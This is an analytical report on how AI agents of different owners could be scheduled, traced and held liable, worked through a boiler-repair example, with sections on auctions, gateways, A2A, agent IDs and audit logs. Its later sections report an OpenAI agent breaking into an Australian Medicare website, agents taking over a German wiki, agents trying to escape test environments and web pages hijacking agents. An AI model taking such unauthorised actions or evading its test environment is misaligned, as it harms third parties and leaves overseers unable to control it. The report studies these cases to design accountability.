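| Matching a task to an agent | Choosing the firm | A shared service can propose firms, and the assistant chooses |
| Ordering a queue | Deciding which household comes first | Each firm, for its own diary |
| Allotting computing power | Giving the firm's agent enough processor time to answer | The agent's operator or its cloud company |
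| Tracking a long task | Knowing on Wednesday whether Thursday's visit still stands | The firm reports, and a shared service could keep the record |

Only matching work to agents and tracking its progress seem suitable for a shared service. A firm's schedule depends on information it doesn't want to publish, such as an engineer's bad back or the priority it gives a landlord who brings it forty jobs a year. Outsiders only need to know when the firm is free. Each operator would also schedule its own processor time, since it pays for it.

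### Announcement, bids, award and report

Designs for matching tasks to agents still borrow from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). Smith wanted a network of sensors and computers to map vehicle traffic without a central controller, and tried out the protocol in simulation. Applied to the boiler, it has four steps:

1. **Announcement.** The assistant sends out a short description of the job, the conditions a bidder must meet (a gas licence, a base nearby), the details each bid must contain (price, earliest visit) and a deadline.
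2. **Bids.** Firms that meet the conditions compare the job with others on offer and decide whether to bid.
3. **Award.** The assistant ranks bids as they arrive. It can accept one immediately if it is good enough, or wait for the deadline.
4. **Report.** The winner sends progress reports and a final result. The assistant can end the contract early, which also ends any subcontracts.

The winner can run the same process, for instance to buy a pump. If nobody bids, the assistant can ask for an immediate reply to learn whether firms are busy, ineligible or not interested. It should wait if they are busy, and loosen its conditions if they are all ineligible.

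Bids in Smith's system are binding, and a machine that wins several contracts works through them in the order received. This is tolerable for sensors, but a firm that offered Thursday at 10:00 to three households and won all three contracts would fail to serve two of them on time. Smith considered letting winners refuse, which requires extra messages, and limiting each machine to one open bid at a time, which leaves machines idle while they wait. *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) lets bidders revise or withdraw provisional bids over several rounds, which lengthens the negotiation.

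For appointments, a short hold would be simpler. The firm holds its Thursday 10:00 slot for fifteen minutes, as ticket sites do with seats, while the assistant checks that a supplier has the pump and that the resident will be at home. The assistant then confirms everything or lets the hold lapse.

Smith also noticed that announcements can overload a busy network, because they keep going to machines that have no time to answer. If 1,000 assistants each announced a repair to 400 firms on the first cold day of winter, the firms' agents would have to read 400,000 announcements for 1,000 jobs, perhaps using a language model each time. Smith proposed reversing the process under heavy load, so that idle machines announce that they are available. In this example, firms with a free engineer would announce it to the assistants.

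Dishonest bidding is a bigger problem. All of Smith's machines served one system, so there was no reason for any of them to submit exaggerated bids. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) restates the protocol for agents with agent cards, and has bidders state their expected completion time and their confidence. A firm competing for money could promise an earlier completion time than it can meet.

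### Assigning everything from the centre

A central scheduler would collect all the jobs and all the free appointments, then choose the cheapest combination. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of giving repair *i* to firm *j*, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if that firm gets the repair and 0 if it doesn't. The scheduler then has to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to two conditions. Every repair goes to exactly one firm (Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each *i*), and no firm gets more visits than its capacity Kⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Kⱼ for each *j*).

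Take three repairs and two firms:

| | Firm A, one visit free | Firm B, two visits free |
|---|---|---|
| Repair 1 | €100 | €120 |
| Repair 2 | €100 | €180 |
| Repair 3 | €110 | €130 |

Every household prefers firm A. If the first household to ask gets it, the total is 100 + 180 + 130 = 410 euros. The cheapest assignment gives firm A to repair 2, whose price would rise the most at another firm, and costs 120 + 100 + 130 = 350 euros.

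The first household now pays 20 euros more so that the second can save 80. A company scheduling its own vans wouldn't mind, but strangers would unless someone reimbursed the first household's 20 euros. The scheduler would also need everyone's true costs and up-to-date diaries, and the authority to make commitments for people who have never met. Central assignment therefore suits a single owner, or a platform whose members have agreed to its rules.

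### Auctions

An auction requires less information, since each firm only has to name a price. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one modelled on the exchanges that sell advertising space in under a tenth of a second. The exchange would send each request to hubs, which manage teams of agents, and score the hubs' bids on price, quality, time and risk. The winning hub could hold a second auction to divide the work among its agents. If too few hubs bid, the exchange would assign the job directly, at a price based on past deals.

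The proposal uses a second-price rule to encourage honest bids. In the simplest version, if two firms bid 240 and 260 euros, the lower bidder wins and is paid 260. It would gain nothing by bidding 255 and would lose the job by bidding above 260.

The rule protects much less when quality also counts, because a firm can improve its score by inflating its success rate without changing its price. Yang and colleagues also set the payment equal to the second-highest combined score plus a small increment, but don't specify how to convert that score into euros.

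For teams, they suggest dividing the money according to Shapley value, the average amount an agent adds across every order in which the team could have formed. Suppose an engineer and a pump supplier can earn nothing alone and 240 euros together. Each would get 120 euros, even though the supplier contributed only an 85-euro pump. A usable version would have to subtract costs first, and someone would have to verify them.

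Yang and colleagues compared their auction with four other ways of assigning tasks in 1,350 simulated runs. It scored 0.934 for quality, against 0.939 for simply minimising cost and 0.929 for picking agents at random. Nine of the ten agent profiles had success rates above 98%, so the choice of agent hardly mattered. The paper describes the auction as the most robust method, but it ranks third of five in the paper's own figures. The simulation also assumed that every agent reported honestly, so it did not test how the auction handles dishonest reports, which are the main problem for an auction among strangers.

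### Dispatch by gateways

An agent gateway is a server that registers agents, checks them and forwards requests to them. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (IAIP; Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes how a gateway could help match agents to jobs. The assistant sends the gateway a signed description of the job. The gateway removes agents that exceed the budget or fall outside its trust rules, ranks the rest and returns a list. The assistant then chooses an agent and contacts it directly.

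IAIP comes closer to a scheduling protocol than most designs, because its messages have fields for a priority, a budget and, after an error, how long to wait before trying again. Afterwards the assistant can report whether the job succeeded, how long it took and what it cost, and the gateway may use this in later rankings. But the rules for filtering and ranking candidates don't use the priority field. IAIP also has no dedicated field for a free appointment, so the gateway could rank a fully booked firm first.

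*Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (MACP; Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes gateways that find an agent for each part of a larger task. The assistant might split the repair into a diagnosis, a pump delivery and an engineer's visit, or let its gateway do so. The pump must arrive before the engineer, or the visit is wasted. MACP would use a Task-based Invocation Protocol to signal the state of each task and control the sequence. The paper outlines the protocol's purpose but doesn't define its messages, and it leaves retries and failures to each application.

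Under the two drafts' routing rule, a gateway searches its own registered agents first and queries another gateway only if it finds no match. A mediocre firm on the assistant's own gateway would therefore get the job ahead of a better firm on another gateway. Both documents are individual drafts without IETF endorsement, and the cited versions expired in August and September 2026.

### Following the job with A2A

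A2A covers the fourth job, tracking. Its specification gives each task one of eight states.

| State | In the boiler repair | What the assistant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The firm's agent has the request | Its place in the queue |
| Working | The agent is arranging a visit | When it will finish |
| Input required | The agent asks for the boiler's model | How long it will wait for a reply |
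| Authentication required | The agent needs a further credential | Whether Thursday's slot stays free meanwhile |
| Completed | The agent reports the job done | Whether the boiler works |
| Failed | The agent couldn't arrange or finish the job | Who bears the cost |
| Cancelled | Someone called the job off | Whether there is a fee |
| Rejected | The agent declines the job | Whether to ask again tomorrow |

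Because the task has states, the assistant doesn't have to stay connected while it waits. It can ask for the status later, or leave a web address where the firm's agent can send updates. Each message also carries an identifier, which the receiving agent can use to detect a repeated request before it sends a second engineer, though A2A doesn't require this check.

Most of the gaps in the last column concern time and money. A2A has no standard field for a deadline, a priority or an expected finish, and no state for a slot on hold. A task marked "working" looks the same after three minutes as after three days. Companies can add these details through extensions, but an agent from an unfamiliar owner may not support them. If the firm orders a pump through another agent, the order becomes a separate task that the resident's assistant can't automatically see.

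### What happens when everyone asks at once

Shared services will have queues of their own. Suppose a gateway can handle 10 requests a minute. In the standard model of a simple queue, requests arrive at random, one server takes them in order, and the average time from arrival to completion is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a server can handle an average of 10 requests a minute and 8 arrive, a request takes an average of 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 minutes, including waiting. At 9.5 arrivals a minute, the average is 1/(10 − 9.5) = 2 minutes, so 19% more traffic makes requests take four times as long. At 9.9 the average is 10 minutes, and at 10 or more the queue grows without limit. Delays rise this steeply because random arrivals come in bunches, and a server that is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog.

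Impatient agents can turn a busy service into a failed one. Suppose each assistant waits a minute for an answer and then sends its request once more, while the first copy stays in the queue. In this model, the share of requests that take longer than a minute is e^−(capacity − arrivals):

1. With 8 new requests a minute, 13.5% of them take over a minute, and the repeats raise arrivals to about 9.1.
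2. The average time rises to 1.1 minutes, and 40% of requests now take over a minute.
3. The repeats push arrivals to 11.2 a minute, which is more than the gateway can handle.

The service started with a fifth of its capacity unused. The calculation treats repeated requests as random arrivals, which is only roughly right. People also repeat requests, but they get bored and stop, whereas an agent will keep trying for as long as its instructions allow.

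If the assistants waited five minutes, they would need to repeat only about one request in 22,000. Agents should also wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that a thousand of them don't all retry in the same second. The gateway can send a suggested waiting time in IAIP's retry field. If it recognises repeated message identifiers, it can also discard the duplicates.

A *rate limit* caps the number of requests a party may send. If the gateway admits 8 of every 9.5 requests, those 8 take half a minute instead of two minutes, and the other 1.5 must be resent later. The cap should apply to each registrant rather than each agent.

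*Priorities* change who waits without adding any capacity. If 9.5 requests arrive each minute and 2 of them are urgent and can interrupt the rest, the urgent ones take 7.5 seconds on average and the others take 2.5 minutes instead of 2. That extra delay seems acceptable when it gets a faster response for a household with a gas leak. But if assistants mark 9 of the 9.5 requests as urgent, those take a minute on average, and the requests honestly marked as not urgent take 20 minutes.

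### Early offers and crowded favourites

An open market would also depend on how agents choose among the offers they receive. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents looked for restaurant meals or home contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained only if the purchase met every requirement, and gained more at a lower price.

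Assistants favored the offer that arrived first, taking it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though the smallest gap, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, was 60% against 13.3%, or 4.5 times.

Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible, and Smith's protocol allows it. If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing. More worryingly, in another of the experiments, customers' total gains fell when searches returned 100 businesses instead of 3. They fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages have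 probably changed.

In a later test, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between hotels, showing all the options at once. Five models, all small, nearly always picked the first hotel in the list, while the other 23 weighed the options. The test varied the order of the list, not the arrival time of offers, so it doesn't show that newer models have stopped rushing to accept early offers. It does suggest that an assistant should collect offers until a deadline and then compare them together.

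Even the models that compared the options chose differently. On identical tasks, one booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and another at $393. A resident who cares about price should tell the assistant so instead of relying on the model's default choices.

Sellers' agents can be hasty too. In *PrefBench* (2026), three models negotiated prices with buyers whose limits they couldn't see. Each model settled in the first round in at least 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations, and earned far less than a simple rule that lowered the price gradually. A boiler firm using such an agent would rarely lose a customer but might not make much money.

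Queues can form when many agents choose the same provider. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 AI agents that each sent one load a day for 30 days, choosing among 20 carriers with limited capacity. On the first day, with the same set of carriers, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of the 50 requests to one carrier. Claude and Gemini agents also chose that carrier most often, so mixing models didn't clearly reduce the crowding. Shuffling the list of carriers made no clear difference either.

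Prices helped to spread the load, because a carrier that received requests for twice its capacity could raise its price by 10% the next day, which sent some agents to cheaper newcomers. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity helped more, cutting concentration by a third and doubling the shippers' gains. In the boiler market, that would mean publishing how many visits each firm has left this week. A firm might object to letting its rivals see how few bookings it has, but publishing only its next available day would probably be enough.

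With GPT and Gemini agents, concentration also rose steeply once each agent could see more than about ten carriers. This result and Microsoft's are reasons to keep lists short. But a short list gives most of the decision to whoever chooses which ten of 400 boiler firms go on it.

### China's scheduling of computing power

China already has public services for allocating computing power. The National Supercomputing Internet, which opened in April 2024 with backing from the Ministry of Science and Technology, offers through one website processing time at computing centres around the country. China Telecom's Xirang platform places jobs in its own data centres and those of other companies. Both fit a wider programme, launched in 2022, to move computing from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper electricity.

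A customer of such a service specifies the chips, time and software needed. The platform compares free capacity and prices, places the job and charges for what the job uses. This resembles centrally assigning three repairs to two firms, and it shows that owners will share a scheduler when what they sell is standard and easy to measure.

Agents are harder to schedule than chips because they are less interchangeable and their work is harder to move. An hour on one chip is much like an hour on another of the same model, but two agents with identical agent cards may give a household very different advice. A platform can also measure whether a chip is idle, and can restart an interrupted calculation from a saved copy on another machine. If a boiler firm's agent stops halfway through a job, it may already have ordered a pump and told the resident to stay at home. Another firm's agent would need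 new permission from the resident and an account of what the first agent did, and it might use a different pump.

### Who sets the order, who gains and who pays

Each firm will decide its own order of work, as it does now. A shared gateway would need a public rule, and Smith explains that a single priority number can't provide one because it would work only if everyone agreed on what is important and importance had only one dimension. A household with a newborn and no heating, a care home with one cold room, and a landlord facing a fine could all claim the highest priority.

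A gateway could charge for urgent requests, which would favour people with money. It could also give each registrant a few urgent requests a year, or accept a signed statement from someone who has checked the need. Rationing seems the best default, because a false alarm uses up one of the registrant's few requests and the gateway doesn't need technical knowledge of the problem, such as a broken boiler. Emergencies such as gas leaks should go to the emergency line instead.

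Bidding rules favour some firms before anyone compares prices. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets a ten-second deadline for bids. A large company's agent can answer in that time, but a self-employed engineer who approves every quote by hand is probably busy with another job. For a repair needed this week, a one-hour deadline would let the engineer compete without inconveniencing the resident.

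Customers eventually pay for losing bids too. If each bid cost five cents in computing and 400 firms bid for every repair, bidding would add 20 euros to the price of a job. Inviting only ten firms would cut that to 50 cents.

Few of the designs deal with the cost of failed work. In the Contract Net, the agent that assigned the job announces it again. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives each agent a fixed budget and stops it automatically when it goes over, which limits the loss but doesn't refund it. Penalizing the agent itself makes little sense, as the paper points out, because many agents exist for one task and then disappear, so the penalty has to fall on a firm or a person.

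For a boiler repair, it would be enough for each side to put down a deposit of 30 euros, which the firm loses if the engineer doesn't come and the resident loses if nobody opens the door. It is harder to prove who was at fault, since A2A's "completed" status is only the firm's own report. A code that the resident gives the engineer at the door would settle most disputes about attendance, but not disputes about the quality of the repair.

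### How far the designs have got

Public designs for scheduling are much less complete than those for identity. A company can already sign its agent's requests under a published standard or register the agent with a running service. For scheduling among agents of different owners, the only part in wide use is A2A's task tracking. IAIP has a priority field but no rule for using it, MACP names a protocol for ordering tasks but doesn't define its messages, and the Agent Exchange auction has run only in a simulation with honest agents.

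The gap matters less than it may seem because most scheduling can stay inside each firm. Calendar programs have exchanged invitations in the standard iCalendar format since the late 1990s, and agents can use it too. Adding a few fields to A2A for a deadline, a hold that expires, the next free slot and the cancellation terms would cover most of what the boiler repair still needs. Engineers could agree on those fields fairly quickly, but firms will find it harder to agree on a common penalty for missing an appointment. Without one, the assistant can't tell whether a repair company that offers Thursday is committing to that day or only hoping to make it.

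## Tracing harm to someone responsible, and what that costs in privacy

Suppose an unknown assistant books ten visits from the boiler firm, at ten addresses where nobody has a broken boiler. The firm loses ten appointments worth 900 euros and wants somebody to pay for them. With working shared services, it would go through these steps:

1. The firm finds the bookings in its own log, along with the agent's identifier, its signatures and the times.
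2. It looks up the identifier in the registry, which names the registrant and gives a contact for the operator.
3. The operator searches its own log for those times and finds the customer account behind the bookings, and so the principal.
4. The operator compares the bookings with what the principal had allowed. The principal may have ordered them, the agent may have misread an instruction, or a web page may have hijacked it.
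5. The firm asks for a correction, a suspension or money.

How far the firm has to trace the agent depends on the remedy it wants. It can block the agent using the identifier alone. To get the remaining visits cancelled or the agent suspended everywhere, it needs an operator that answers its messages. It needs the legal name of somebody who can pay only if it claims the 900 euros, so most complaints could end without the firm learning who the principal was.

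### The first proposal

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version of this path a year before *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which has the same lead author. The 2024 paper proposed an ID that combines a set of attributes with an identifier for a single instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The attributes could include the company running the system, the system's safety documents and past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that it created or that created it. Identifying each instance is much finer-grained than the Agent Name Service's single registration for each version.

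Chan and colleagues' main example of tracing is a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates helpers at several AI companies. The telephone company stores each helper's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the helpers to the original agent, and from there to the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could also trace the callers through their network addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose AI companies that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without one.

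The paper also lists three attacks on an ID. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption stops the first attack, and a signature stops the second. Stopping the third requires a way to bind the ID to what the agent sends. These measures don't ensure that the ID's contents are accurate. The paper notes that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes its safety.

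### Where the path breaks

Missing logs are probably the most common problem. If the boiler firm keeps its log for a year but the operator deletes its own after 30 days, a complaint made on day 31 can be traced to the operator but no further. The operator may have deleted the log for a good reason, such as protecting its customers' privacy.

A copied key would lead the firm to the wrong party, because the firm's log would show the genuine identifier of an assistant that had nothing to do with the bookings. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to defend themselves, and say that an ID should probably not be the only or conclusive evidence. If the operator's log shows no such bookings, either somebody stole the key or the operator is lying, and the firm can't tell which without a third party's record.

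Tracing harm through a chain of agents gets harder with each extra operator, because any of them may lack a usable record. If each operator has one 90% of the time, and the gaps are independent, the records for a chain of five operators are complete only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Users can also prevent tracing on purpose. As the 2024 paper points out, a user who copies the text of one agent's session into a new agent leaves the operator no link between the two to record.

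If the registrant is foreign, even an accurate registry entry may be of little use. The firm would have to sue abroad, or get a judgment at home and have it enforced abroad, and either would cost far more than 900 euros.

An unregistered agent can't be looked up. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who summarised proposals from a workshop of 25 specialists, worry about operators who hide their involvement and about future AI systems that run themselves on poorly monitored computers with no human principal. Tracing won't help much against either. The 30-euro deposit would protect the boiler firm better, because the firm can keep the money without knowing who paid it.

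### Records that several parties keep

An operator's log can't prove much to an outsider, because the operator could have edited it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore want each party to record its own part, and an independent service to sign and store the records. In the boiler repair, their four types of record might contain:

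- **Interaction:** the resident asks for a repair for up to 300 euros.
- **Delegation:** the assistant lets the firm's agent charge up to 250 euros.
- **Action:** the supplier charges 85 euros for a pump. The payment service records this, since that is where the charge takes effect.
- **Authorization transition:** the resident cancels the permission on Wednesday evening.

All the records carry the same trace number, and each also carries the number of the event that led to it, so an auditor can put them in order. A transparency log confirms that each record existed at a certain time. In the draft's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that the airline won't cancel. Three agents handled the booking, and without linked records the user can't tell which one to blame.

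Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a cheaper version in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with. They say this requires more trust in the operators. It seems good enough for a boiler repair, because the resident's and the firm's sides have opposing interests and each would hold the other's signed records.

The draft acknowledges that it can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. It also works only after the event, so it would help the firm prove that ten bookings were false but wouldn't stop an engineer from driving to the first address.

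The IETF has been slow to take this up. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session that would lead to a working group, arguing that present logs can't connect a user's intent, the delegations and the resulting actions across organisations. The IETF declined in July, but held an exploratory AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of proposed solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of what the work should cover.

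Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposed charter, asked how to audit a chain in which some steps use browser cookies or API keys (fixed passwords for software) instead of OAuth. Cookies and API keys don't normally show who delegated the job, and a small parts supplier may well use one of them.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI told the agency responsible,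 Services Australia, that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

The notice arrived 83 days after the breach. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the government was furious about the delay. The table breaks down the delay and shows where registering the agent might have helped. All dates are Australian, and the last two rows overlap with the rows above.

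| Stage | Time | Would registration have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Possibly, if the agent had identified itself and Services Australia had noticed the intrusion |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days | No, OpenAI already knew whose agent it was |
| Until staff saw the email on 11 September | 35½ hours | No, though a list of urgent security contacts might have |
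| Until staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September | 4 days | No, they had to test the system |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days | No |
| From the email until Services Australia asked OpenAI for details on 22 September | 12 days | No, the email had offered a briefing |

Only the first delay has much to do with identity. OpenAI found the breach by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If every request had carried a signed identifier for its run, and Services Australia had complained on 19 June, OpenAI could have looked up that run directly, which might have cut the 54 days to a few.

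But registration would have helped only if the scheme covered a company's internal tests, and a scheme for commercial agents might not. An agent that breaks into a server can also leave out its name, so OpenAI would have had to add the signature at the edge of its network, where the agent couldn't remove it. Most importantly, Services Australia would have needed a reason to look for the name in its logs, and it didn't know about the intrusion until OpenAI emailed it.

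The second delay was OpenAI's choice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own account and on reports in the Guardian, the company wanted to finish its investigation first and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A legal deadline would have shortened this delay more than any registry. EU data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. A similar rule for break-ins by agents would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI gave it.

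Hadfield and colleagues propose a different kind of disclosure, the model deployment card. An AI company would regularly publish figures, perhaps every quarter, on how its models behave in use. These could cover misuse by customers and attempts by agents inside the company to escape their test environments. The cards would show trends that tests before release can miss, but they would have been too slow for the Medicare breach. OpenAI would not yet have known about the breach when publishing a July card, and the October card would have come out after the government had announced it.

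In another incident, earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but it accepted that such incidents need more openness, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). A registry would have helped the wiki's editors by identifying the agents' owner sooner, but it wouldn't have obliged the owner to tell them anything.

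The two cases may understate what registries can do, because OpenAI is a large company that keeps detailed records and has a reputation to protect. An identifier would be more useful against a careless small operator that never reviews its logs, and least useful against a criminal, who wouldn't use one.

### Who should pay

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But a registry entry only identifies who is responsible for the entry, much as a number plate leads to the person who registered a car. Knowing who that is doesn't establish whether the driver, the garage or the manufacturer caused a crash. This hardly mattered in the Medicare case, because OpenAI built the agent, ran it and set its task. For the ten false bookings, a different party could have done each of these things.

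The case for making the user pay is that the user chose to send an agent, set its goal and hoped to gain from it. Komaitis and Chowdhury hold that people and organisations remain responsible for the objectives they set and the permissions they grant. Users who had to pay would also set tighter limits on their agents. But the rule is harsh on a resident who gives an assistant a short, sensible instruction, only for a deceptive web page to make it do something harmful.

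The *operator* is in a better position to prevent harm. It chooses the agent's tools and settings, keeps the logs, can switch the agent off and can buy insurance. Komaitis and Chowdhury point out that a software agent, unlike a human one, usually has a company that builds and manages it. Courts have some practice in holding operators responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its website chatbot gave a customer about a refund. But a small operator can't inspect the model it rents and may not be able to pay for the model's mistakes.

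The *developer* knows the model's weaknesses best and can fix them for everyone at once, which is the usual argument for making manufacturers pay for faulty products. But the developer doesn't write the operator's instructions or choose the user's goal. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might refuse to supply small operators.

Some people propose letting an injured party sue the agent itself, as it can sue a company. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies that agents would run. Hadfield and colleagues think letting agents be sued could have benefits, such as making businesses more willing to sign contracts with them, but doubt that accountability requires it, since existing law can already hold people and companies responsible. They also warn that owners could shift their liability onto an agent. If that agent owned nothing, the boiler firm could win its case and still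 collect no damages.

For small claims, the most workable rule is probably that the operator pays the injured party first, then recovers the money from a user who gave a bad instruction or a developer whose model failed. The injured party would have to trace the harm only as far as the operator, which has the logs needed to work out who was at fault and could keep its customer's name private. The rule doesn't help when the user runs the agent at home, because the user is then also the operator.

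### What a stable identifier reveals

The same identifier that lets the boiler firm trace an agent also lets other companies combine their records about its owner. Suppose the resident's assistant uses one identifier everywhere, and in one month it books a boiler repair, orders medicine, asks about a smaller flat and submits a job application. Any two of those companies could match their logs, and a data broker that bought all four logs would have a fairly intimate picture of someone who is ill, short of money and looking for work.

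Websites already track people through cookies, but an agent's requests can reveal more. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airline websites, which shows an interest in flying, with telling an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction also reveals the traveller's reasons. No company in the chain needs all of this information, yet audit trails exist to link an instruction to the actions that followed.

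Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the trace number that joins the records in their design also links a person's activity across services. A company that receives a request can see roughly how big the wider job is and who handled it earlier. Even if the transparency log stores only a hash of a conversation, the entry shows that the conversation took place and when.

A registry could also compile a list of the resident's dealings without seeing a single message, if the boiler firm, the pharmacy and the recruiter each asked it about the assistant on first contact. The receipts and one-hour status tokens in GoDaddy's code could avoid this, provided the agent fetches them itself and shows them to each service. A government could still demand the registry's records or the operator's. Chan and colleagues list such demands among the risks, along with theft of the database that connects IDs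 to user accounts. Their later *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to pick out particular agents and their users.

A less obvious danger is that some people could be shut out of services. Services might score users by their agents' records and turn some away because of a pattern that is merely correlated with fraud. People who run an agent on their own computer could lose access because no company issues them an ID. Some of them use agents because a disability makes websites hard to use, so a rule against unregistered agents could leave them with no service at all. The 2024 paper suggests a free, automated service for such users, like Let's Encrypt, which issues web certificates.

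### Hiding the name and keeping the trail

With *separate identifiers*, each service has a different name for the same agent. The assistant's software can create each identifier by hashing a secret number together with the service's domain name. The boiler firm gets the same identifier on every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer. The pharmacy gets an unrelated one, and neither can work out the other's without the secret. Hadfield and colleagues build their proposal on this idea. The registry would know which person or company is behind each identifier, and a service that suffered harm could ask it to trace the agent.

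Using a separate identifier with each firm makes it harder to warn firms about a dishonest agent. An assistant that cheated one boiler firm would have a clean record at the next, and the two firms couldn't tell from the identifiers in their logs that they had dealt with the same assistant. The registry could count complaints across all of an agent's identifiers and tell a firm only the total, but that total would include malicious complaints. Separate identifiers also do little to protect privacy in a boiler repair, because the resident has to give the engineer a home address, which can link records as well as an identifier can.

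*Selective disclosure* lets an agent prove one fact from a credential and hide the rest. A common method works like this:

1. An issuer checks the resident's name, country and insurance.
2. It adds a random number to each fact, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes.
3. The assistant shows the firm the signed list, the words "insured up to 1,000 euros" and the random number that goes with them.
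4. The firm hashes the two together and finds the result in the list.

The random numbers stop the firm from guessing the hidden facts, which would otherwise be easy for something like a country, with only about 200 possibilities. But each signed list is unique, so two firms that received the same one could match their records. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials. The firm would then know that somebody is insured without knowing who. To let the firm make a claim, the credential would need to include a way to reach the insurer.

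*Escrow* keeps the name with a neutral third party, which releases it only under set conditions. Hadfield and colleagues would require that the agent had caused harm and that the release followed due process of law. Escrow preserves the most traceability of the three methods, but it is slow. The firm might decide that 900 euros doesn't justify a court application, and a swindler could rely on that by keeping each theft small. The escrow holder also becomes an attractive target for hackers and governments. It could reduce the risk by splitting the decryption key among three bodies, such as itself, a court and a privacy regulator, so that two of the three would have to agree to decrypt a name.

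The methods work better together. The boiler firm could get an identifier of its own, proof of insurance, and a promise that an escrow holder has the name. Most disputes would then go to the insurer, and only a serious one, such as a burglary, would justify opening the escrow.

### Should registration be compulsory?

The best argument for making registration compulsory is that under a voluntary scheme, honest operators sign up while those most likely to cause harm stay away. People affected by an agent also can't always insist that it be registered. Services Australia, for example, never chose to deal with OpenAI's agent. Number plates are compulsory for much the same reason, since people can't choose which drivers might hit them. Compulsion would also solve the problem that identifiers are of little use to the first companies that adopt them.

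Supporters of voluntary registration reply that criminals will ignore the law or register with stolen documents, so the burden would fall on hobbyists, small firms and people with something private to protect. A law passed now could also lock in the wrong design, because nobody yet knows which facts about an agent predict whether it will behave well. Voluntary adoption has worked for https, which Chan and colleagues observe became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines pushed for it. Hadfield and colleagues say that their scheme needs no new law or public body and could start with industry adoption.

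The comparison with https is weak. Browsers could warn users about every site that lacked a certificate because the user's own software made the connection, but when a rogue agent connects to a government server, there is no user's browser in between to give a warning.

A sensible middle course is to regulate certain actions instead of agents in general. Hadfield and colleagues note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they would apply stricter checks when an agent opens an account, rents AI chips or orders biological materials to be made. The 2024 paper suggests regulating large payments and contact with people, such as phone calls. Under its proposal, agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests.

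Under such a rule, banks and telephone companies would do the checking, and many of them already have to identify their customers. An assistant could book a boiler repair without registering, and would have to identify itself only if it tried to move thousands of euros or call hundreds of strangers. The rule wouldn't have caught the Medicare agent, which opened no account and paid for nothing. For break-ins like that one, requiring AI companies to monitor their own agents and report intrusions within days would help more than requiring registration.

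## China's national standards and plans for agent registration

China's standards authority has announced that it intends to make identity codes for AI agents mandatory, but hasn't done so yet. The standards and plans Chinese authorities published between May and November 2026 are guidance, and none of them would require, for example, a boiler firm in China to register its booking agent.

### What each document orders

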